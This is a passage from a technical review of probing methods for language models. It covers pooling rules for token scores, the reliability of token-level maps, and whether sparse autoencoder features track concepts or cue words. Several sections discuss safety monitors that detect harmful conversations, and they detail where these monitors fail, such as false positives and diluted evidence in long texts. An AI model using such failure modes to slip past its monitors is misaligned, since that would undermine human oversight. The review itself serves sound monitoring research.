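The rolling rule that worked well on Gemini's long prompts did worst here on two of the three models. The gains were much smaller in chemistry, where averaging the top eight windows added 1.2 to 2.1 points over the softmax baseline. For Llama, the standard deviation across repeated runs was 2.8 points.

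He and colleagues also report that, at a 1% false-positive rate, their method improved the share of harmful conversations detected by 35.55% relative to strong baselines. This is probably a gain in percentage points, because their other headline figure, a 16.80% increase in log-space AUROC, is exactly the difference between 82.15 and 65.35. The relative increase would be 25.7%. The paper shows the detection rates only in a graph. If the baseline had detected 40% of harmful conversations, for example, a relative gain of 35.55% would raise this to 54%, while a gain of 35.55 points would raise it to 76%.

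It is less clear why the method works. As text A showed, a single high-scoring token can fill all of the top eight windows, because eight is less than the window width of 16. So although He et al. say that the method requires several windows to support a decision, their formula requires separate pieces of evidence only if no single token scores high enough to fill the top eight.

He and colleagues score a new conversation with a running average of the window scores, giving the newest window a weight of 0.1, rather than with the average of the top eight windows. They tested the baseline with the same kind of running average, so their method's advantage probably comes from the direction the probe learns in training. Detection got worse for both methods when the running average gave more weight to recent windows.

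The choice of harmless examples also affects which rule performs best. In one biology test, the harmless texts were ordinary chatbot conversations, and the mean slightly outperformed the new method on Qwen and Gemma. In the other, both the harmful and the harmless texts were about biology, and the mean scored only 26% on Gemma, compared with 73% for softmax and 74% for the new method. Averaging over all tokens may detect a conversation's topic but not its intent.

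He and colleagues then tested the probes on 448 harmless prompts that placed sensitive biological terms in contexts such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. Every probe did worse than on the main biology tests. The new method beat the softmax baseline by 1.5 points of ordinary AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen, but ranked only second among the methods tested. A language model trained as a classifier also did worse on these prompts, so pooling can't be the only cause of such errors.

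Requiring sustained evidence does not prevent false positives in long expert conversations, because harmless technical language can keep the scores high for many windows. The new method also wrongly flagged players who wanted advice on a game about spreading a disease. In such cases, the probe needs more accurate token scores, because the misleading evidence is spread throughout the text.

### Where a simple rule is enough

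Much of this complexity may be unnecessary for short texts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared three rules on versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The texts were true and false answers to questions and the first 120 words of positive and negative reviews.

For truthfulness, the last token's score gave an AUROC of 0.957 to 0.969. Averaging scores over the answer lowered this by 0.007 to 0.016, a significant loss for two of the three models. For sentiment, the last token's score gave an AUROC of 0.968 to 0.983, which left little room for improvement. Averaging over the review raised this by 0.006 to 0.015, but none of the gains were significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

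The max was worse in all six cases, by 0.043 to 0.101. Sadeghi and Becker point out that this was not a fair test of the max, because they fitted the direction only to last tokens and then applied it to every token. For the mean, they fitted a new direction to the averaged states.

The texts were very different, which may explain why the good results for the last token seem to contradict McKenzie and colleagues. By the last token of a short answer, the model has all the information needed to judge it. A conversation may end with a polite phrase or a technical detail, and the last token's state may mainly reflect that.

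In their study of financial texts, Hazenoot and colleagues found that the most accurate probe used the last token for environmental topics and max pooling for social topics and corporate governance. They pooled hidden states rather than scores, so their max pooling differs from the max rule in the table above. The differences between rules may be mostly due to chance. For governance in Llama-3.1-8B, max pooling had an accuracy of 86.4%, while the rule they had chosen on separate validation data had 86.0%, with a margin of error of 1.6 points.

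Averaging can also work well for safety monitoring. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) averaged the hidden states over all tokens of a model's response and trained linear probes to detect unsafe responses. The mean AUROC across six models was 96.5% on one dataset and 88.6% on another. They also trained probes on the average over the first 128 tokens of solutions to mathematics problems, which predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 77.9%. These results make the mean a strong baseline, but they don't show that it beats the other rules.

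### Matching the rule to the concept

For a brief mention in a long text, the best-supported choice is the maximum over short windows. The calculation favours it, and it worked on Gemini's long prompts. But the evidence for very long texts comes from one study of one model, in which the researchers had inserted the cybersecurity requests themselves. Finding one doubtful claim in a 300-page report is a similar problem, but a probe for uncertainty might produce many more or far fewer misleading peaks than a probe for harmful requests.

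In theory, taking the mean of the token scores has an advantage when a text sustains a tone, and that advantage should grow with the text's length. The reviews Sadeghi and Becker used were too short to test this properly. Hazenoot and colleagues provide some support, using artificial paragraphs that varied in how many sentences were on a given topic. Their probe's mean score tracked the number of on-topic sentences better than a competing measure did, but the two measures differed in more than how they pooled token scores. The mean is the natural choice for measuring how much of a text is hedged, but not for detecting whether it contains any hedge.

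When a judgement depends on the whole text, the last token works well if the text ends at a predictable point and the model has computed the judgement by then. True and false answers meet these conditions, but the high-stakes conversations apparently did not. Attention is more flexible because it can select a different position in each text. However, it needs training texts about as long as those it will score, or it may dilute the token it selects.

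A conflict between two statements is harder to capture in one score, as when one inspector passed the bridge and another closed it. Taking the max would preserve the disagreement if the model represents it at one token. But if the model represents only the two verdicts, a mean or max along one direction cannot always distinguish disagreement from agreement.

MultiMax could in principle detect conflicting evidence, because it uses several directions. Suppose "passed" scores 1 along the first direction and 0 along the second, and "closed" scores 0 and 1. The two maxima then add up to 2 if the inspectors disagree and to 1 if they agree. But the sum is also 2 if one inspector passed the bridge and the other closed a tunnel, because adding the maxima does not check whether both verdicts are about the same structure. Kramár and colleagues used the rule only for cybersecurity, so its use for detecting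 conflicting evidence is untested.

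## How far can a token-by-token map be trusted to show location?

Pooling combines token scores into one score for a text, but inferring which tokens were responsible for that score is much less reliable. For a three-token sentence, the token scores (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) have the same mean, so under mean pooling a sentence label fits both equally well, even though the first map places the concept at the first token and the second spreads it over the whole sentence.

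Training on more sentences narrows down which tokens a probe might score highly, but doesn't necessarily leave only one possibility. If "may" occurs in many uncertain sentences with different words around it, training tends to produce a probe that scores "may" highly. But attention carries information about "may" to later positions, so a probe could also detect the uncertainty at the next word or at the full stop.

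### One sentence label, many token maps

Machine-learning researchers call this problem multiple-instance learning, in which groups of items, known as bags, have labels but the individual items do not. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, apply it to hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They treat each response as a bag of tokens, and assume that a correct response contains no hallucinated tokens and a wrong one contains a few. Under this assumption, no token in a response labeled correct is hallucinated, but a 20-token response labeled wrong has 1,048,575 possible sets of hallucinated tokens.

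HaMI, a method from Niu and colleagues, scores every token in a response and averages roughly the top tenth of the scores. Training pushes this average up for wrong responses and down for correct ones, so the detector's own scores determine which tokens it learns from. Niu and colleagues test how well it separates wrong responses from correct ones, which it could do using tokens that come after the error, not the error itself.

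They also penalize the squared difference between neighbouring scores. A lone peak of 1 among zeros gives a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, while a gradual rise and fall of 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 gives 4 × 0.5² = 1. The penalty therefore favours scores that change gradually, even where only one token is wrong.

Learning from bags can still help detection. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier trained on all the tokens of a statement was better at judging truth in nearly every case than one trained only on the last token. This suggests that useful signals often lie before the last token, but it isn't evidence that the classifier locates them correctly.

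Some detectors have no token scores to map. A linear probe with mean pooling gives the same result whether we average the token scores or score the average hidden state. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) instead converts each hidden state into a list of learned values, takes the largest value of each kind across the response, and scores the combined list. As with MultiMax, the result can combine evidence from several tokens. We could credit each token with the values it supplied, but a token that supplied a 3 would lose that credit if another token had a 4 of the same kind, even if its own hidden state stayed the same.

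### Equal accuracy on sentences, very different maps

Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, found that a sentence label can reveal little about location. They used only sentence labels to train the RoBERTa model to recognize uncertain sentences in the CoNLL-2010 hedge data, then compared its token weights with the cue words that annotators had marked.

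Each token gets a raw weight a between 0 and 1, and the model averages the tokens' states, weighting each in proportion to a^β. Raising β gives tokens with higher raw weights a larger share of the average. For example, raw weights of 0.9 and 0.3 give a ratio of 3 to 1 when β is 1, and 9 to 1 when β is 2.

| | Sentence F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 86.3 | 8.5 |
| β = 2 | 87.2 | 67.3 |

The two versions classify sentences almost equally well, but only one singles out the cue words. In an excerpt that begins "Th17 cell may not be correct", the version with β = 1 gave every word a raw weight of 0.99, which amounts to plain averaging. The sharper version gave 0.99 to the two cues, "may" and "seems", and close to zero to most other words, though it also gave 0.94 to "not". Bujel and colleagues attribute the difference to the attention layers below, which spread information about the sentence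 over many tokens before the model applies the weights.

RoBERTa's attention runs in both directions, so its state at a cue can reflect the words that follow. Models that generate text have causal attention, which adds another source of error.

### Why the map lags behind the words

With causal attention, a model's state at a token can't reflect the words that come after it. Any probe must therefore give "certain" the same score in "The witness was certain, until she saw the photograph" as in "The witness was certain, because she saw the photograph". If annotators mark the word as overturned in the first sentence but not in the second, a probe at that token has an AUROC of exactly 50% on such pairs.

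The score can start to rise at "until" and may not peak before "photograph" or the full stop. A token-by-token comparison with the annotation would then give the map no credit, even if the probe classified every sentence correctly.

A model can gather information later than the wording requires. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts about numbered boxes whose contents change. Probes suggested that the model gathers a box's contents only after the phrase that asks about that box, although the objects appeared much earlier. A token-by-token map of this information would highlight the question rather than the earlier description.

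The probe itself can make a concept seem to occur later in the text than it does. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) scores each position using the largest value each learned feature has reached so far, so one strong token can keep the score high for the rest of the text. A jump in the score may show where the evidence appeared, but a high score at a later token is weak evidence about that token.

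### Tests with a known location

A map is easier to judge if researchers know in advance where the problem lies. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (Alsamarneh and Alhussein, 2026) uses requests to configure a network switch in which the location of the problem was known. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B turned each request into a command made of keywords, which belong to the manufacturer's fixed syntax, and parameters, which the user has to supply. One request was for traffic statistics on "the port serving our core switch uplink" but didn't identify the port, so the parameter was ambiguous. In other requests, the description of the task was unclear.

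The test set had 198 requests with graded levels of both kinds of ambiguity. Alsamarneh and Alhussein averaged token entropy separately over the keywords and the parameters of the generated commands. They compared these averages with the ambiguity levels using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Parameter entropy correlated with parameter ambiguity at 0.43 to 0.54 in most settings, and at 0.85 when the model was also given a template of the command. Keyword entropy correlated with ambiguity in the description at 0.36 to 0.54.

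They conclude that token entropy separates the two sources of ambiguity, but this conclusion needs two further correlations that they don't report. If a missing port number raised the entropy of keywords as much as that of parameters, both published correlations could still be positive, and entropy would show only that something was unclear. The averages also cover all the words of one type, so they can't show which parameter is missing, and they locate the uncertainty in the model's command, not in the request that caused it.

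In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where mathematical reasoning goes wrong. They split the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model into segments at blank lines, then used Gemini 3 Pro, with some human checking, to label each segment valid or invalid. They counted an error as starting wherever an invalid segment followed a valid one.

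Mean entropy rose sharply at these points, and invalid segments had higher entropy than valid ones overall (p < 0.001). The small p-value means the difference in averages is unlikely to be chance, but the two groups could still overlap heavily. The main results include no AUROC for individual segments, so we can't tell how often a spike in entropy marks an error rather than a harmless choice of wording or method.

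More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of the trace, but this figure partly reflects how much the models wrote afterwards. Zhu and colleagues found that models write much more after going wrong. If an error in the sixth of ten segments leads the model to write 20 extra segments, the error's position shifts from 60% to 20% of the way through the trace.

They also restarted failed traces from the last valid segment. In more than 20% of cases, at least one new continuation reached the right answer. This fits the idea that the next segment caused the failure. To confirm it, they would also need to restart after that segment and find that the model recovers less often.

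An error-correction method that tries alternative continuations where entropy is high raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 51.3% to 59.8%. The method also cuts off reasoning that runs too long, and removing that rule lowered accuracy by 6.8 points. The main ablation doesn't compare high-entropy segment boundaries with random ones, so the gain is weak evidence that entropy spikes mark the errors.

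### Probes trained on labelled entities

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used training labels that specify where in a text the hallucinations are. They had models write long factual answers. Claude 4 Sonnet marked the names, dates, citations and other entities in these answers, then searched the web for each one. If it found no adequate support for an entity, every token in the entity's span got the label "hallucinated".

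A span can be longer than the error. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Training therefore begins by scoring every token against its span's label and gradually shifts to scoring only the highest token in each span. In testing, too, an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, in per cent:

| | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
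|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 71.2 | 71.4 | 86.7 | 90.5 |
| Long medical answers | 64.7 | 60.4 | 87.3 | 90.6 |
| Trivia | 84.2 | 81.0 | 94.8 | 98.3 |
| Mathematics | 68.9 | 79.3 | 86.4 | 87.5 |

The adapters are small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's layers during training, so the probe in the last column partly reads states that training has changed. Even this probe caught only 72% of the hallucinated entities in long factual answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones.

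The labels are imperfect, which limits how much these figures can show. A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels for 84% of a sample of 50 entities. When Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The test also measures location less directly than the token labels suggest. It compares false entities with true ones and ignores the text between them, except in mathematics, where the score covers the whole solution. Outside mathematics, a probe could therefore give high scores to ordinary words between the entities without lowering its AUROC. The test also uses only the highest score in each span, so the result doesn't show whether the probe picked out "02" or "born".

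Many errors lie in the relation between tokens rather than in any single token. In "Marie Curie discovered penicillin", the person and the drug are both real, but she didn't discover it. A causal model can represent this mismatch no earlier than "penicillin". If the sentence is reworded as "Penicillin was discovered by Marie Curie", the model can represent it no earlier than her name. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that such errors fall outside a strict entity-level approach, and that their labelling process sometimes marks a whole clause instead.

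### What token labels buy

Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, compared training on token labels with training on sentence labels for the same tasks. They used LSTMs, an older kind of network, which read each sentence in both directions. They also tested a simple baseline that scores a word by how often it, and the short phrases around it, occur in positive sentences. The table gives mean average precision, which is 100 when a method ranks all the marked tokens above all the others:

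| | Word and phrase frequency | Sentence labels | Token labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty cues | 81.8 | 87.9 | 96.5 |
| Grammatical errors | 37.8 | 47.8 | 59.1 |
| Negative phrases | 44.2 | 54.4 | 67.7 |
| Positive phrases | 47.6 | 56.5 | 67.4 |

Token labels gave better results than sentence labels in every task. The gap was smallest for uncertainty cues, where the frequency baseline also did well, probably because a few words such as "may" account for many of the cues. With a fixed threshold for marking tokens, the network trained on sentence labels reached a token F1 of 73.3 on uncertainty, compared with 79.1 for token labels. On negative phrases it reached only 19.2, compared with 37.0. Sentence labels therefore seem to work best when a small set of words signals the concept, which is also when a map is most likely to show just those words.

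Sentence labels take less work, since an annotator makes one decision per sentence and doesn't mark boundaries. But a label for a whole text becomes less informative as the text gets longer. If an answer contains 40 independent claims and each has a 5% chance of being false, 87% of answers contain at least one error. Most answers get the same label, even though most of their tokens are correct.

Obeso and colleagues describe their labelling as expensive, but labels made for one model's answers can be used to train probes on other models. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's answers as when trained on Mistral's own, with AUROC differing by at most 2 points.

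Transfer between kinds of text was less even. When tested on trivia, probes trained on long answers came within 5 points of those trained on trivia. When tested on long answers, probes trained on trivia stayed about 10 points behind, however many examples they had. Both sets of probes were trained on labelled entity spans, so the experiment shows the value of training on long texts but doesn't test whether token labels transfer better than sentence labels.

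### Checks on a claim of location

The most direct check is to compare the map with spans that people marked without seeing it. Goldberg and colleagues did this for their attribution maps, but no such comparison exists for U-Space's uncertainty maps. Disagreement between annotators limits how precise the check can be, and even the two BioScope linguists often disagreed about where a scope ended. Bujel and colleagues point out that agreement with people makes a map plausible but doesn't show that the model relied on those words.

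Deleting the highlighted tokens from the text and running the model again tests more directly whether the model relies on them. Dropping only their scores from the average doesn't test this, because removing the highest values always lowers an average. Bujel and colleagues tested LIME, which masks random words in thousands of copies of a sentence to estimate how much each word affects the classification. It reached a token F1 of 57 on uncertainty cues but only 2 on one set of grammatical errors, perhaps because masking a wrong word doesn't make a sentence grammatical. Deletion can also miss a word that matters. If "may" and "possibly" express the same doubt, removing only one of them might have little effect.

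The drop in score after deleting highlighted tokens should be compared with the drop after deleting random tokens that are equally frequent. Without matching for frequency, the comparison is too easy, because most words in a sentence are common ones such as "the", while highlighted tokens are often rarer, and deleting a rare word may disturb the model more whatever the concept. Hallucinated entities need the same control. Invented names are probably rarer than real ones, so a probe might partly be detecting rarity, which a test on equally rare real names would reveal. The main experiments on networks, reasoning and entities don't include this control. Rei and Søgaard's frequency baseline comes closest, and on uncertainty cues it scored only 6 points below the network trained on sentence labels.

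Training probes at nearby positions tests how precisely a map locates a concept. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) trained separate probes at different positions in a 24-token window around the description of a beaker, to see where a model encoded the beaker's state. Each position needs its own probe because a model may represent the same information differently a few tokens later, where a probe trained elsewhere would miss it. If probes three tokens before and after the highlighted one do equally well, the map marks a region rather than a single token. If accuracy rises only after the highlighted word, as it would after "certain" in the sentence about the witness, the concept may be about that word, but the model represents the concept elsewhere.

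## Do sparse autoencoder features respond to concepts or to words?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have 65,536 unlabeled features, so anyone who wants an "uncertainty feature" has to search for it.

The usual search is contrastive. Researchers collect one set of texts with the concept and another without it, and record how strongly each feature activates at every token. They reduce each text to one number per feature, often the maximum over its tokens, and rank the features by how well these numbers separate the two sets. A common measure is Cohen's d:

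d = (mean with the concept − mean without it) / standard deviation within the sets

Suppose a feature's maximum averages 5 in reasoning texts and 3 in other texts, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in each set. Then d is 0.8, which by convention counts as a large effect. If the values are normally distributed, the AUROC is only 71%.

A large d doesn't show what the feature responds to. These are the activations we would expect from three imaginary features:

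| Text | Cue-word feature | Doubt feature | Mixed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge may be unsafe" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "There is no longer any doubt about the bridge" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "One inspector passed the bridge. The other closed it" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "Both inspectors passed the bridge" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three features look identical if we compare only texts like the first with texts like the last. We can distinguish them using texts like those in the middle two rows, but researchers usually have to write or search for such texts.

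Comparing more similar sets of text helps only partly. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward with 1,000 low-reward pieces of reasoning from the same pool. Both sets contain reasoning, but they can still differ in whether the solution is complete, which confounds the comparison.

### Finding features through a vocabulary

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from a list of words to look for reasoning features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The list had ten expressions: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". They chose these from the words that appear much more often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in reference solutions to the same problems.

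Their ReasonScore rewards a feature for being active near these expressions, from two tokens before to three after, and penalizes it for being active elsewhere:

ReasonScore = s(near) × H^0.7 − s(elsewhere)

Here s is the feature's average activation in that part of the text, as a share of the total for all features. H is 0 if the feature is active near only one of the ten expressions and 1 if it is equally active near all of them. A feature that is equally active near two has H = ln 2/ln 10 = 0.30 and keeps 43% of the first term. The score therefore penalizes a feature that detects only "wait", but not one that detects the whole list.

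Galichin and colleagues inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 whose activity matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The uncertainty features responded to varied wordings, including "I'm not entirely sure", "This is a bit ambiguous" and "this is just a guess". But 15 of the appendix's 16 excerpts illustrating uncertainty contain at least one of the ten expressions used to find the features, as we would expect.

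Their other experiments give more reason to take the features seriously. In one, they stopped the model from writing any of the ten expressions while it reasoned. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. Banning the same number of random words lowered it only to 48.6% on average. The expressions clearly affect the model's performance, so even a feature that detected only these expressions might matter to how the model reasons.

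Galichin and colleagues also searched for the 46 features in SAEs trained on other combinations of model and text. None had a close match in an SAE for the original Llama model on ordinary text, and only 4% had one after that SAE was trained further on reasoning text. When they combined the reasoning model with reasoning text, 51% to 60% had a match. A feature that only detects the word "wait" should already appear when the original model reads text full of "wait", so these results are evidence against the simplest word-based explanation. The evidence isn't decisive because, as they acknowledge, fine-tuning may have rotated an existing feature so far that it no longer counted as a match.

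The steering results are harder to interpret. On MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, 9 of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and 8 lowered it by up to 4. Galichin and colleagues ran further tests on the best nine and on one that shortened the reasoning. Feature 61104, their example of an uncertainty feature, raised the AIME score most, to 66.7%. It also shortened the reasoning slightly, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain. But the gain amounts to 20 solved problems instead of 16, and it comes from the best of ten features. The comparison was also with the unsteered model, not with a random feature steered equally strongly.

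They also asked GPT-4o to describe what changed when they steered each feature and to group the features by function. None of the groups was about uncertainty, and GPT-4o put feature 61104 under "Semantic Elaboration & Conceptual Depth". A feature can evidently get one name based on what activates it and another based on what it does.

### Why sparsity might favour a cue

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that searches like these tend to find cue words, and give a mathematical reason why they might. They describe the hidden state of a model that is reasoning as

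h = a·v₁ + b·g

The direction v₁ represents a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g represents whatever varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the division into steps, and b is its strength. The average squared length of g is 1, shared equally among n dimensions.

Suppose an SAE already has one feature for v₁ and one for each of the n other directions, all perpendicular. Its activations z then minimize

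squared reconstruction error + λ × Σ|zᵢ|

where λ is the penalty that keeps activations sparse. Because the directions are perpendicular, we can treat each coordinate separately. For a positive coordinate x, the cost is (x − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = x − λ/2. If x is smaller than λ/2, the best activation is zero. The penalty therefore moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and deletes the small ones.

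A strong cue survives this easily. If a = b and λ = 0.5b, its activation falls from b to 0.75b. The varied part has the same total strength, but each of its coordinates is typically only b/√n, and the threshold is 0.25b. The theorem puts an upper bound on how much of the varied part's energy (its squared length) the SAE recovers:

b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√n/(2b)

| Dimensions of the varied part | Typical coordinate | Bound on recovered energy | Exact expected value |
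|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25b | 48% of b² | 15% |
| 64 | 0.125b | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 0.083b | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The last column gives the value of an exact expression from the proof. The cue keeps 56% of its energy in every row. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

The theorem is meant to motivate the experiments, not to describe how SAEs train. The directions in a real SAE aren't perpendicular, and they far outnumber the hidden state's dimensions. A real SAE can also learn a separate feature for a phrase or a pattern of argument that recurs often enough. In the theorem, nothing in g recurs because g is pure noise.

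The most important assumption is that v₁ represents a word, which the mathematics doesn't require. If a model represents doubt along the same direction however the text expresses it, that direction is also fixed, and the penalty treats it like a cue. Braun and colleagues derived a conflict direction from prompts without uncertainty words, which suggests that this is possible. An SAE could still miss such a direction if it were weak, because the penalty sets any coordinate below λ/2 to zero. The theorem shows that a sparsity penalty suppresses directions that vary, but experiments would have to show whether a concept's direction varies with the wording.

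### Inserting a few tokens

Ma and colleagues tested features in 22 configurations across six models, varying the layer, reasoning dataset or ranking method. They compared reasoning texts (worked mathematics problems in one dataset, answers to general questions in the other) with ordinary web text, all 64 tokens long. In each configuration, they selected up to 100 of the top features, usually ranked by Cohen's d on the maximum activation.

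For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most in reasoning texts. They then inserted three of these tokens into 500 ordinary texts, either at the start, scattered through the text or in place of other words. Some variants used pairs or triples of neighbouring tokens instead. They tried eight methods in all and classified each feature by the one with the largest effect, measured as Cohen's d between ordinary texts with and without the insertion. These are the shares of features that responded, over both datasets:

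| | Large effect (d of at least 0.8) | Any effect (d of at least 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | 23–66% | 45–90% |
| Galichin and colleagues' Llama model and SAE | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 1–8% | 43–56% |

According to the abstract, 45% to 90% of the features activated after a few tokens were inserted. This range covers the 14 main configurations (the first two rows) and includes small effects. With 500 texts in each group, a d of 0.2 is unlikely to be chance, but it corresponds to an AUROC of only about 56%. Averaged over the 14 configurations, 74% of the features showed at least a small effect and 44% a large one, which is still a serious problem for calling them reasoning features. The abstract's range excludes the Gemma 2 results, which are much weaker.

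For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22, the insertions raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning. Ma and colleagues describe this as parity, but the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning.

In the same configuration, putting the tokens at the start worked best for 70% of the features. With causal attention, the states at those tokens can't depend on the ordinary text that follows, so the feature would have activated there just as strongly if a proof had followed. A feature that represented "this is probably reasoning" could respond to "Wait" at the start and stop activating once the text turned out to be a recipe, but the maximum over tokens would record only the first response.

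### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues then examined up to 20 features per configuration that had not responded to the insertions. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and some passages that activated it, and had the model guess what the feature detects. Gemini then wrote ordinary texts that matched its guess, and paraphrased the reasoning passages to remove what it had guessed.

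An ordinary text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature above half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini made five attempts at each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop after three successes of each. In the main configurations, it classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence for 236 of them.

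One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active on reasoning that worked through a problem one part at a time. It was also strongly active on the sentence "To pack the fragile china securely, I need to wrap the plates separately". According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects language about breaking a mental or physical task into separate steps. The china example shows that "reasoning" is the wrong label, but a feature that detects this kind of language isn't just responding to a single word either.

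The paraphrases may also lose some of the reasoning in the original passages. In one original, Jane has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, and the text continues "So, the operation I need to perform is subtraction". The paraphrase states that subtracting the amount given away yields the number left. The arithmetic is the same, but the paraphrase gives the method without showing anyone working out what to do. If reasoning means working something out, the paraphrase has removed some of it. Gemini wrote the paraphrases and also gave the final verdicts, and Ma and colleagues describe no human check of either.

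### How strict is the test?

A feature counts as genuine only if it is active on reasoning and much less active on other text, does not respond to typical reasoning phrases in other text, and stays stable under paraphrase. Gemini makes up to 50 attempts to find failures and stops once it has three of each kind. This shows that counterexamples exist, but not that they are common. Many useful detectors would probably fail the same test. For example, the harmful-intent probe made this kind of error when it flagged a novelist's list of fictional diseases.

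Ma and colleagues could also have missed mixed features because of the order of their tests. They didn't run the paraphrase test on features that had already responded to insertions. The mixed feature in the first table responds to a cue word alone, so they would have classed it as driven by tokens without learning that it also responds to doubt when there is no cue word. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out mixed features.

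Taking the maximum probably excluded features that rise only slightly at every step of an argument, and 64 tokens leave little room for an argument anyway.

The candidates were also not good detectors of reasoning to begin with. In one configuration, Ma and colleagues ranked the features by AUROC instead of Cohen's d, and the top 100 averaged only 66.7%. If single features separate reasoning from web text this poorly, the information may lie in several features together, a possibility that Ma and colleagues also leave open. Suppose one feature responds to "I'm not sure", another to "this is speculative" and a third to "the sources conflict". If we paraphrased one of these phrases into another, the first feature would stop responding, but the highest activation among the three would hardly change. To test this, we would have to check whether another feature in the group becomes active when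 the first stops responding.

One result supports Ma and colleagues without depending on their strict definition. When they selected the top 100 features separately on each of the two reasoning datasets, only 11 to 32 features appeared in both sets, depending on the model. If the features tracked reasoning in general, the sets should have overlapped much more.

Their steering study adds little. They amplified the top three features in Gemma 3 12B, and none improved its accuracy. They call the changes minimal in the abstract, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another. Both are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering may often have kept the model from giving a usable answer. Galichin and colleagues did find gains, but they used another model and picked the best of 46 features,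 so the two results don't contradict each other. Neither result shows whether a feature responds to a concept or only to a cue, because a feature that merely makes a model write "wait" more often might also make it check its work.

Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' SAE but not ReasonScore, so they didn't test the 46 features as a set. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) published a peer-reviewed version of their paper under the same title. They don't discuss these tests in it, but they concede that the ten expressions may not capture every pattern of reasoning.

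### From reasoning to uncertainty

A contrastive search may be even more likely to select a cue for uncertainty than for reasoning, because a few hedges recur constantly while doubt expressed without a cue takes many forms. If the model also represents these forms in different ways, they resemble the varied part of the theorem, and the search would mostly return features for the hedges.

Starting from words doesn't always lead to this, though. Braun and colleagues' score still helped to predict wrong answers when the reasoning contained none of the words used to build the score. But its directions average over a dozen or more words, while a single SAE feature may have specialized in one phrase.

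The insertion test would need changing before anyone applied it to uncertainty, because inserting "perhaps" can make a sentence uncertain, and an uncertainty feature should then respond. Inserting "wait" into a recipe, by contrast, doesn't turn it into reasoning. A fairer test would use cue words in sentences that express no doubt, such as "There is no longer any doubt about the bridge". The paraphrase test would need less change, because a reader can check whether "One inspector passed the bridge. The other closed it" still leaves it uncertain whether the bridge is safe.

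Ma and colleagues tested features for reasoning, not uncertainty. Galichin and colleagues identified their uncertainty features from text in which the model expressed doubt, and didn't compare the features' activations with predictive entropy, semantic entropy or wrong answers. A feature could therefore respond reliably to "I'm not sure" even when the model would give the same answer every time it was asked.

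An SAE might also have no feature for some kinds of doubt. Galichin and colleagues' SAE accounted for 68.5% of the variance in the hidden states according to the preprint, and 84.2% according to the published version. No feature captures the rest, which could include a faint signal of uncertainty. The SAE also reconstructs each token's state separately, so its training does little to favour features for what a whole passage has in common. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) instead learns features from chunks of text.

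## What is gained and lost when features are learned from longer spans?

Researchers train a standard SAE to minimize a sum with one term per token:

Σ (‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + sparsity penalty at t)

where xₜ is the hidden state at token t and x̂ₜ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. If a text stays doubtful for 50 tokens, this sum is the same whether one feature is active throughout or a different feature at every token, provided the reconstructions are equally good.

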